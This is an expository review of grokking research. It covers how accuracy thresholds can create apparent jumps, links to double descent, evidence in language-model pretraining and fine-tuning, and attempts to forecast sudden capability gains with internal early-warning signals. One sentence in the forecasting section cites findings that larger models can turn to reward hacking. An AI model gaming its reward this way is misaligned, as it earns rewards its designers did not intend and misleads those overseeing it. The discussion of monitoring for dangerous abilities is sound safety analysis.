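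Kumar and colleagues argue that researchers should study loss because it is what training reduces. They also say that a late fall in test loss implies a late jump in test accuracy, but not the reverse. The first half of that claim is too strong. In Zhao's example, a network's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test input. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy stays at zero if some wrong answer always has a slightly higher probability.

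### How measurement can create a jump

Suppose a model predicts quantities, and its average error starts at 1 and halves every 1,000 steps on both training and test examples. After step 3,000 the training error keeps falling at that rate, while the test error halves only every 4,000 steps. Neither curve jumps or has a plateau. To get an accuracy, a researcher counts a prediction as correct if its error is below some threshold:

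| Threshold | Training error crosses it | Test error crosses it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Step 2,322 | Step 2,322 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Step 4,322 | Step 8,288 | 3,966 |
| 0.01 | Step 6,644 | Step 17,575 | 10,931 |

The same run can have no delay or a long one, depending on the error threshold below which an answer counts as correct. Using a threshold can also make test accuracy appear to jump. If every test error is within 10% of the average, then with a threshold of 0.05, test accuracy goes from 0 to 100% between about steps 7,700 and 8,800, while the average error falls only from 0.056 to 0.045.

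Kumar and colleagues found this problem in a real run when they repeated the experiment from *Omnigrok* in which a small network imitates another. They scored one run with several thresholds. Some thresholds produced apparent grokking and others did not, although the training and test losses fell together throughout. Levi and colleagues made a similar point about their linear model, and the dispute over emergent abilities in language models is partly about the same issue.

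In classification, it is clear whether an answer is correct, but researchers still have to choose the accuracy at which they count a network as having generalized. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares 29 runs with different random seeds. The times at which test accuracy first reached 95% form one cluster, but the times for 99% form two, because accuracy oscillated after the initial rise in nine runs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) accounts for such oscillations by requiring 98% accuracy in three consecutive evaluations.

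Vedantam and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires accuracy to come close to the highest level the network reaches and stay there. A classifier can meet this rule and count as having generalized even if its accuracy never exceeds 60%. The rule excludes networks that permanently lose their accuracy, as in anti-grokking.

The line between grokking and ordinary learning can be just as arbitrary. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) classifies runs with a weight decay of 1 as grokking and runs with a weight decay of 2 as early generalization. The first group took 3,398 steps on average to reach 99% test accuracy, and the second took 1,528. The researchers chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing the results.

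Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with it off. When they scored networks on random data after each epoch with dropout off, the networks, especially narrow ones, appeared to fit 2 to 14 times sooner. Small networks were also the ones that seemed to generalize without a delay, so the scoring may explain part of that result.

How sudden a rise looks depends on the scale of the time axis. In the division run, test accuracy climbed between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. That climb looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, where it fills only the last sixth of the plot, but it fills the last nine-tenths of a linear axis. The final phase of Nanda and colleagues' addition run took only 4,600 of 40,000 epochs, so that rise looks fairly sudden on either axis.

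Some jumps do reflect an abrupt change inside the network. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* tests for this in modular arithmetic by comparing networks across different moduli, using a measure of their internal representations instead of accuracy. Near the boundary between generalizing and not generalizing, a sharp transition explained the results much better than a smooth crossover. The two differed by 16.8 on AIC, a score for comparing statistical models, where a gap above 10 is usually considered large.

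### What to report

A paper that claims grokking should give readers enough to check the claim against other definitions:

- Training and test loss, and training and test accuracy, all from the same run.
- The thresholds for fitting and generalizing, the results with at least one other choice, and whether accuracy had to stay above the threshold.
- How often the researchers evaluated the network, and whether dropout was on.
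- Results for several random seeds, including the runs that never generalized.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) comes close to this standard. It separates the time when test accuracy first exceeds 95% from the time after which it stays above 95%, and it records relapses and runs that had not crossed that threshold by epoch 50,000. It also reports the number of successful runs alongside their average time, because the average alone can make grokking look faster and more reliable than it is.

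The number of seeds can change how a run is classified. Song and Ye sorted 1,736 combinations of network size and modulus by whether all runs had a delay, and using five seeds instead of ten changed the category of 76 combinations. The choice of threshold mattered less for their main conclusion. When they raised the test threshold from 98% to 99%, grokking began at about half the predicted network size instead of about two-thirds, but the ranking across moduli was nearly as accurate as before.

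Papers that measure a network's internal structure should also report when they measured it. Truong compared networks held at two slightly different weight norms. The effective rank of their embedding tables was almost the same when the networks grokked, but with further training it barely changed at one norm and fell sharply at the other. To make the jump easier to compare between papers, Miller and colleagues fit the same type of curve to training and test accuracy, and used it to measure when the jump happened and how sharp it was instead of judging these by eye.

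### A second descent

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises as the network overfits, then falls again as training continues. Model-wise double descent is the same pattern as network size increases. Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found both across a range of tasks and architectures, and the effect was stronger when more of the training labels were wrong.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, show what this looks like. They trained three plain networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after giving 30% of the training images a wrong label. The largest network went through three phases:

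1. Until epoch 100 it learned only the correctly labeled images, and the test loss fell.
2. Until about epoch 7,000 it also learned the wrong labels, and the test loss rose.
3. From then until epoch 100,000 the test loss fell again, although the network still fit the wrong labels.

The two smaller networks showed no second descent within a million epochs, even though they eventually fit the training labels about as well. In the largest network, the signals for correctly and wrongly labeled images began to separate at around epoch 1,000, long before the test loss began to fall again. This resembles the hidden progress in grokking. But the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well, so separation alone doesn't produce a second descent.

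The test loss in the original grokking run also rose for a long time before it fell, and Power and colleagues call this a double descent. The accuracy curves are much less alike. A network with epoch-wise double descent has learned something useful before it overfits, while the division network was still near chance after it had memorized its training set. Grokking doesn't require the test loss to rise, at least under the broader definitions, since the loss falls throughout in Levi and colleagues' linear model.

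Some definitions make grokking even harder to distinguish from double descent. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) defines grokking as delayed generalization with a test loss that both rises and falls, a definition that also fits Kubo and colleagues' largest network. The paper builds on the linear classifier of Beck and colleagues, which groks only when the number of noisy inputs is close to half the number of examples. With a weak penalty on the logits, the classifier groks whenever the number of noisy inputs is between half the number of examples and the full number. It first overfits and then generalizes, after a delay that grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

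### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and double descent have the same cause. In their account, networks learn some patterns quickly and others slowly. Test performance improves late when a quickly learned pattern generalizes badly and training eventually favors a slower one that generalizes well.

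Their model describes a network as a set of patterns. At time $t$, pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly with probability

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its learning speed, $b_i$ is when it is halfway learned, and $\gamma_i$ is the share of examples it eventually covers. Each pattern also has a score for how well it generalizes. When several patterns cover an example, the model averages their scores, unless one of them is the pattern that training favors, in which case only that one counts.

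Three patterns are enough to produce both kinds of curve. The first is a quick heuristic that generalizes well, the second memorizes the training set, and the third is slow, generalizes well and is eventually favored. To see how this works, suppose that the heuristic and the slow pattern generalize perfectly and that memorizing doesn't generalize at all. The formula then gives these test accuracies:

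| Share covered by heuristic and slow pattern | After the heuristic | After memorizing | After the slow pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 60% | 30% | 86% |
| 2% and 100% | 2% | 1% | 100% |

The first row is double descent and the second is grokking. They differ only in how many examples the heuristic and the slow pattern cover.

Davies and colleagues found such a heuristic in the division task. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero. These equations make up 1 in 97 of the table, so getting them right roughly doubles accuracy from its chance level of about 1%. Accuracy on the other test equations then drops below chance, probably because dividing a nonzero number by different numbers never gives the same answer twice. Any answer the network has memorized for that number is therefore wrong for the test equations that divide it. The bump in accuracy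 is easy to miss on an ordinary plot but clear on a logarithmic one.

They also point to similar interventions that work in both settings. Heckel and Yilmaz removed epoch-wise double descent by adjusting the step sizes of different layers so that the layers learned at matching speeds. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues sped up grokking by giving the embeddings a higher learning rate than the decoder.

Davies and colleagues predicted that grokking would appear as networks get larger, not just as training gets longer. They trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, the final test loss fell slightly, rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again, a pattern they call model-wise grokking.

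This result may have a simpler explanation. Song and Ye found that larger networks generalize in fewer epochs, so a medium-sized network that has only memorized after 400,000 steps may just need more training. Model-wise grokking would then be ordinary grokking cut off at a fixed step. Training every network until its test accuracy stopped changing would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Reasons to keep them apart

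According to Davies and colleagues, Power's team distinguished grokking from double descent because grokking happens so long after the network has fit its training set. In Kubo and colleagues' largest network, the second descent began before the network had fully fit its training set. But this is a difference of degree, and the pattern model can produce a delay of any length between fitting the training set and generalizing.

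Weight decay is a more serious problem for a shared explanation. Davies and colleagues note that in work on double descent, weight decay limits what a network can learn and can prevent it from picking up slower features. In grokking, however, it usually speeds up the slow solution. They suggest that it does so by hindering memorization, but their model has no term for weight decay and so can't predict which effect will dominate. The model also takes the learning speeds as given, whereas the theories of circuit efficiency and late feature learning are attempts to explain why one solution is slower or eventually favored.

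Grokking also usually appears on clean data, while double descent is strongest when many labels are wrong. This difference isn't absolute, because Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, when trained without weight decay, memorized wrong answers and still generalized, much as Kubo and colleagues' largest network did.

Later work supports parts of the case for a common explanation of grokking and double descent. Song and Ye's comparison of how long networks take to memorize and to generalize is good evidence that learning speeds matter in grokking, but it doesn't test double descent.

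*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends the circuit efficiency explanation to networks of different sizes. It predicts model-wise double descent only when the training set is well below a critical size. In that case, test accuracy rises with network size, falls as the networks come to rely on memorizing, and rises again once they are large enough to grok. With more data, accuracy rises without a dip. This could explain why some experiments find model-wise double descent on arithmetic and others don't.

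*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* compares double descent and grokking using one measurement, the effective number of parameters a network uses to make predictions on a given set of inputs. In both, test error kept falling past the point of a perfect training fit as a gap opened between this number for training inputs and for test inputs. Networks in both settings can therefore fit their training examples in a complicated way while treating new inputs more simply. The gap is only correlated with the improvement in test error, though, and different causes could produce it.

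## Does grokking occur in large language models?

A large language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It usually goes through that text only once or a few times, so most batches are new to it and the loss on them is close to a test loss. Pretraining has nothing comparable to the training of the arithmetic networks, which fit a small training set early and were then trained on it thousands more times.

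Something like grokking could still happen with part of the data. The model would have to do well early on one group of examples because it had trained on them, and only much later on similar, equally hard examples that it had not trained on. If the second group were harder, the delay might only mean that models learn easy material before hard material, and common words before rare ones.

### Late robustness

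Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for delayed improvement on adversarial examples, which are test images changed very slightly in whatever way most raises the network's loss. These images look the same as the originals to a person.

Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs from ordinary starting weights. Its accuracy on altered images began to rise only after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it was almost as high as on unaltered ones. They call this delayed robustness. They also found it in networks trained on handwritten digits and other photographs, and in a 12-layer transformer that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. The transformer learned only from Shakespeare, though Communications of the ACM calls it a large language model.

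Humayun and colleagues' explanation concerns the inputs at which neurons switch on or off. They took small steps away from an example in 25 perpendicular directions, forward and backward, and counted the neurons that were on at some of the resulting 50 points and off at others. This count, the local complexity, typically fell at first, rose while the network fit its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the places where neurons switch moved away from the examples and gathered near the boundaries between classes, so small changes to an image had less effect. The researchers say they don't know why the second fall happens so late.

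The word "always" in the title of "Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why" is too strong, because delayed robustness disappeared or came much later when the networks used batch normalization. ResNets normally include it, so the effect is missing or weaker in the standard version of the network.

The attack can also make a network look robust when it isn't, because it follows the gradient and can fail when the gradient becomes tiny. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks to reduce this problem. They still saw late robustness on digits and Shakespeare. They also found that Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million weights, became more robust to very small changes in the token embeddings during pretraining.

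Fahradyan and colleagues link this robustness to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. If a neuron has weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance from its input $x$ to the point where it switches is

$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For example, a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no offset is 0.04 away from switching when its input is (1, −0.7). If the first value grows to 100, the distance grows to about 59. The researchers proved that one large enough value keeps an example away from every switching point if every neuron gives that value enough weight.

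To test the link, they set the largest activations to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
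| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

The large activations clearly matter, but removing them cut accuracy by at least half, and a damaged model may be easier to fool for other reasons. The attack changed more than 93% of the intact Pythia model's predictions, so even that model was barely robust.

There is therefore good evidence for delayed robustness in small networks without batch normalization, but only weak evidence for it in language model pretraining. In the image networks, robustness improved after accuracy on ordinary test examples had already leveled off. This differs from grokking in modular arithmetic, where test accuracy itself rises late.

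### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task closer to what language models do. They tested whether a transformer could combine two facts without writing out the steps. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964".

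They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 basic facts and on some of the inferred facts that follow from combining two of them. They left 5% of the basic facts out of these combinations, so the model saw these isolated facts only on their own.

With 7.2 inferred facts for each basic fact, training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000. Until then, accuracy on unseen combinations of the non-isolated facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps, or about 1,100 passes through the training data. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

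The ratio of inferred to basic facts strongly affected the delay. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding more entities while keeping the ratio at 9 left the gap between training and test accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the training data matters rather than its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

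But in this setup the ratio also measures the training fraction. Each non-isolated fact leads to an entity with about 19 non-isolated facts of its own, so there are about 19 possible combinations per basic fact. Ratios of 7.2 and 18 therefore mean training on about 38% and 95% of the possible combinations. If the ratio stays constant as entities are added, so does this fraction.

Wang and colleagues point out that the result is also compatible with circuit efficiency. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorizes everything has to store about 8.2 facts for every basic one, while a network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact. Adding entities increases both amounts in the same proportion. In modular addition, dataset size matters because more data increases only the amount a memorizing network has to store. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that stronger weight decay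 sped up grokking on this task.

### Why comparison carried over to new facts

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues translated the network's internal states into the tokens they most resembled. They also replaced individual states with those the network produced for a slightly different question and counted how often the answer changed. In the grokked network, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the connecting entity, here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact, which is about her.

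When grokking began, the network's middle layers already represented the connecting entity, but it had little influence on the answer. Its influence grew during grokking, which suggests that the upper layers were gradually learning the second lookup. Before then, the network had probably memorized most answers directly.

This circuit explains the failure on isolated facts. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact that comes second, and training does not lead them to store a fact that never appears in that position. Performance on these facts improved when layers shared weights, which lets the lower and upper layers use the same stored facts.

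The network also grokked a second task, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age, and this time it succeeded on isolated facts too. It looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so each fact needed to be stored in only one place.

On a harder version of the comparison task, the grokked transformer scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, scored between 11% and 37%, and guessing would give 33%. But these two models had to find the relevant facts among thousands in their prompts, while the small transformer had trained at length on those facts alone. These scores therefore don't show how much a large language model would gain from grokking.

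These experiments are good evidence that a transformer can grok a simple form of reasoning over facts. They depend on a small, clean dataset and many passes through it, so they don't show that the same thing happens in pretraining.

### Questions from Wikipedia

Real collections of facts usually contain too few combinations for grokking. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The dataset has only about 0.5 inferred facts per basic fact. A transformer trained on the original comparison questions reached 100% training accuracy but showed no late improvement on facts it had never practiced combining.

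The researchers then used a language model to generate more facts and questions. This raised the ratio to 8 for comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for composition questions, which chain facts together. They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps:

| Task | Practiced facts, new combinations | Facts never practiced in combination |
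|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% |

Without the added data, the figures in the second column were 59% for comparison and 3% for composition. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between the two tasks with invented facts. Abramov and colleagues saw only modest gains when they replaced the short facts with full Wikipedia paragraphs.

The abstract reports up to 95–100% accuracy on the benchmark, but that figure is for the comparison task with short facts and comes from the best of three runs. The data are also less natural than the title suggests, because the researchers expanded 60 comparison questions about places into 8,000. The experiment shows that adding combinations can produce grokking on a narrow set of real relations, though some of the added facts were false. It doesn't show that ordinary text contains enough combinations for grokking to occur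 without such additions.

### Following a model through pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They measured each checkpoint's loss on samples of the training text and its accuracy on benchmark questions. The samples covered mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

Li and colleagues counted a training example as memorized once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They grouped training examples by when the model memorized them and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar text. In the four mathematics pairs they plotted, benchmark accuracy jumped after the training loss had leveled off. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. They call this local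 grokking because different parts of the data go through it at different times.

Li and colleagues use a very loose standard for memorization. In one check they used loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 22% on average (the geometric mean), and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%. A model that had memorized a passage would give nearly every token in it a probability close to 100%. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that OLMoE may have reached a low loss on some examples before it trained on them. In that case, the low loss would already be a form of generalization.

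Another problem is that the researchers grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy has to jump at that checkpoint. A jump after the training loss levels off could simply mean that the questions are harder than the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the scores partly depend on that extra training.

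Li and colleagues also measured changes inside the model. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers listed the main experts each example used, layer by layer, and counted the changes needed to turn one example's list into another's. After memorization, this distance fell between examples from the same domain, so the model was processing them in more similar ways. The distance between mathematics and code examples did not fall steadily, which is evidence against a general drift in the routing.

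The distance's correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98, and Li and colleagues propose it as a way to monitor generalization that takes almost no extra computation. But they calculated these correlations only from the point where accuracy began its sustained rise. The rank correlation for mathematics, −0.949, is what four checkpoints with one tie would give. With so few points, almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy.

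The OLMoE study also proves a generalization bound for a mixture-of-experts model, but the bound assumes fixed routing, so it can't explain why the routing changes. The study is reasonable evidence that a model keeps reorganizing its computation after the loss on some examples has settled, but not good evidence that OLMoE grokked.

### Grammar with and without exposure

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues designed a test closer to the usual split between training and test data. They pretrained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

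For each pair of sentences, they identified the key phrase that contained the difference, such as "this sketch" versus "this sketches". They called the pair exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. They then measured how much later the model reached 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs than on exposed ones. In the 60-million-weight model, the lags were as follows:

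| Grammar test | Lag in steps (three runs) |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first test ("this sketch") | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, second test | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, changed verb ("Paula references") | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, changed subject ("students perform") | 300, 900, threshold not reached |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went") | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat existing" | 500, 400, 400 |

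The paper reports delayed generalization in five phenomena. The researchers started with 67 tests and excluded any that the model learned too early or never learned well, or that didn't suit the method. Six tests met these initial criteria, and the researchers dropped the one with no lag from their main analysis. Excluding these tests makes sense for measuring a lag, but it means the results don't show how common such lags are.

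As a control, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the same sentence pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes unchanged. For each of the five phenomena, the real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two runs. This rules out group size as the explanation, but not frequency or difficulty. A phrase that appears in the training text is likely to contain common words, and the model may learn the grammar of common words first.

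The definition of exposure makes this problem worse. A pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model first sees the phrase after it has begun to answer correctly. The split therefore partly measures how common a phrase is. A better test would remove randomly selected phrases from the training text and compare them with similar phrases left in. Matching the two groups by word frequency would also help.

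The models were also far from fitting their training data. The training loss was 4.9 at step 600 and still 4.0 at step 2,000. A loss of 4.0 corresponds to an average probability of about 2% for each correct token. The lags therefore occurred while the models were still learning basic language. Muckatira and colleagues call the pattern an analogue of grokking and say that such a lag differs from the long gap in the original experiments.

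Their results also leave the effect of model size unclear. The smallest model reached the threshold on unexposed pairs earlier than the largest one on most tests. They suggest that limited capacity forces a model to find general patterns sooner, but the largest model trained at half the learning rate, which could also explain the difference.

These experiments show that small language models learn to handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, sometimes hundreds of training steps earlier. It is still unclear whether familiarity itself causes the gap.

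### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning often makes several passes through a small dataset, so it meets the conditions for classic grokking more easily than pretraining does. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network that had already grokked would apply its skill to new facts during fine-tuning. The paper used the same kind of invented facts as Wang and colleagues, but with a transformer whose layers share their weights.

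This network fit its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it also began to produce the correct connecting entity for isolated facts, but it took more than a million steps to give the right final answers reliably. The researchers then trained another network with extra examples, so that every isolated fact appeared in both positions. It learned the same circuit within 300,000 steps. They conclude that grokking in this setting extends a method the network already uses for other facts to poorly practiced ones, and that enough examples can make the long training unnecessary.

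They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts, along with old facts and combinations of old facts. When a new fact came first in a question, the grokked network could often complete the reasoning immediately. When the new fact came second, the network found the connecting entity but failed to give the right answer. The network needed either another grokking phase or much more data to learn to use new facts in both positions.

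A network trained on isolated facts only in the second position also generalized late, but its middle layers did not produce the connecting entity. During fine-tuning, it memorized the new facts without learning to combine them with old ones. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers with shared weights. Their results are a reason to check what a network has learned even after it has grokked, but they don't show how fine-tuning affects large language models in general.

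In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If the model almost never succeeds at first, it has little to learn from, and its reward can stay near zero for a long time before it rises sharply. A sharp rise on the training tasks is late learning, not grokking, because the model hadn't yet mastered the tasks it was practicing. Barak and colleagues' parity networks had a similar plateau when trained on fresh examples. A run would count as grokking only if the model first earned high rewards on its training tasks and began to succeed on comparable unseen tasks much later.

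## Does grokking help to anticipate sudden gains in AI capability?

Grokking is a reason to doubt that developers can use ordinary tests during training to predict what a model will soon be able to do. In the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Fourier circuit had been forming for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose.

Suppose the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. A model could fail every test of it while most of the necessary circuit is already in its weights, then acquire the ability with a little more training. Developers who looked only at the model's answers would have no warning, so they need to measure what is happening inside it.

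Nanda and colleagues give the prospect of sudden gains as one reason to develop progress measures. They cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that making a model as little as 30% larger can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also argues that grokking's broader value lies in the push for better internal measures, but reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

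The argument relies on the claims that an ability can build up unseen and that internal measures would reveal it in time. The first claim is well established in small networks, but the second is much less certain because a useful warning has to come early and without frequent false alarms.

### Three kinds of jump

Grokking is a sudden gain within a single training run. Hidden progress is possible there because each training step updates the weights produced by the previous one.

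A jump in capability can also appear between models of different sizes, when only the largest do well on some task. This differs from a jump within one training run because each model starts from its own random weights, so nothing that built up inside a small model carries over to a larger one. Grokking could still contribute indirectly if only the larger models have time to grok, which may explain the model-wise grokking that Davies and colleagues reported.

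Successive releases from one company can also score very differently on the same test. They may differ in size, data, training methods and the tools they can use, and the test itself can exaggerate the change. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% then raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 61%. Test scores from two releases can't show whether anything like grokking happened while either was training.

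### Does the scoring create the jumps?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. As Nanda and colleagues point out, Wei's team also found that cross-entropy loss fell smoothly as models grew.

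Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. If a correct answer has $n$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

$$p^n$$

If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is correct, raising the per-token accuracy $p$ from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. With partial credit for each correct token, the same model's score rises steadily.

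This is a good reason to use finer scores for forecasting, but the jumps can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so a model's usefulness can rise as steeply as its all-or-nothing score.

Later work found ways to predict some of these jumps. Hu and colleagues (2024) let models attempt each task many times, which reveals success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. They used this shift to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain even under continuous scores, and that models perform no better than chance on these tasks until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

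Jumps within a training run can also appear when ability is measured with a continuous score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After about 1 billion tokens of training, repeating a random sequence lowered the models' loss by only 0.022. At the next checkpoint examined, at about 2 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by 9.7. The checkpoints are far apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it appears.

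Nanda and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for such jumps. Induction needs two attention heads, one that records which token came before each position and another that uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token. Each is nearly useless without the other, so gradient descent barely improves either at first. As one head gets better, improving the other reduces the loss more, so progress accelerates.

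A model can improve suddenly without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict repeated sequences and gave it new examples at every step, training and test loss fell sharply together. Test loss fell later than training loss only when they limited the training set to 512 examples.

### Has anyone predicted grokking in advance?

Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a network will suddenly generalize. Their two main measures of its progress depend on frequencies that researchers can identify only after it has done so.

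*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* looks for signs of grokking in the first 400 training steps. It measures how strongly the training loss oscillates, after removing its slow trend, and compares this with test accuracy at step 10,000 across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The two measures vary in similar ways across these combinations. But the paper counts any generalization as grokking, even with no delay, and it doesn't report an error rate for forecasts based on the oscillations. It also notes that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking.

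Song and Ye predict the network size at which grokking begins, not the training step. They measure how long networks take to generalize by training them until they do, so the method saves no time for the ten primes they started with. Their extrapolation to larger primes is a real forecast. They predicted a limit of about 168 for consistent grokking, with a 95% range of 149 to 193, and all five exceptions fell within that range. However, the method has to be recalibrated for each training setup.

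In their work on spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues do predict the step. Their formula for the number of steps left is

$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}$$

where $\tilde H$ is the current entropy. They report an average error of 4.1%, but they measured it one step before grokking. The average run grokked at step 14,360, so 4.1% is about 590 steps, at a point when only one step remained. For a forecast made at an arbitrary time, they give a 95% range of about 6,000 steps either way.

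Truong and colleagues also report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first moment when the forecast was within 20% of the true grokking step. That moment can be identified only after grokking has occurred. Early forecasts may also be accurate simply because the formula starts close to the average grokking time, giving 13,300 steps at the starting entropy of about 0.78. The researchers compared seven predictors but did not include a simple countdown from the average.

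The entropy signal is also unreliable. On permutations, the test for a collapse in entropy gave advance warning in only five of ten runs that grokked. It would also have given a false alarm for the perceptron that never generalized.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* reports false alarms most clearly. The method tracks how much probability a network gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and fits a simple linear model to how these values change over a short window. A large error in the fit means the network's behavior is changing in a way the model can't follow, and this triggers the alarm. On 17 new runs, five of which grokked, the results depended heavily on the threshold:

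| Error that triggers the alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

On another set of random seeds, the middle rule caught no grokking runs at all.

A false-alarm rate of 50% is worse than it sounds if the event is rare. If five of 100 training runs will develop some dangerous ability, an alarm that detects 80% of those five and goes off in half of the others would go off correctly four times and falsely about 47 times.

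*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses the order of training updates. It takes two random batches of training examples, $A$ and $B$, updates a copy of the network on $A$ and then $B$, and updates another copy in the opposite order. The signal is the difference between the resulting weights, relative to the sizes of the two updates:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

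If the loss surface isn't curved, the order makes no difference and $\mathcal{D}$ is zero. The signal rose before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in all 15 on a task about nested parentheses. Only two runs in these experiments failed to grok, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

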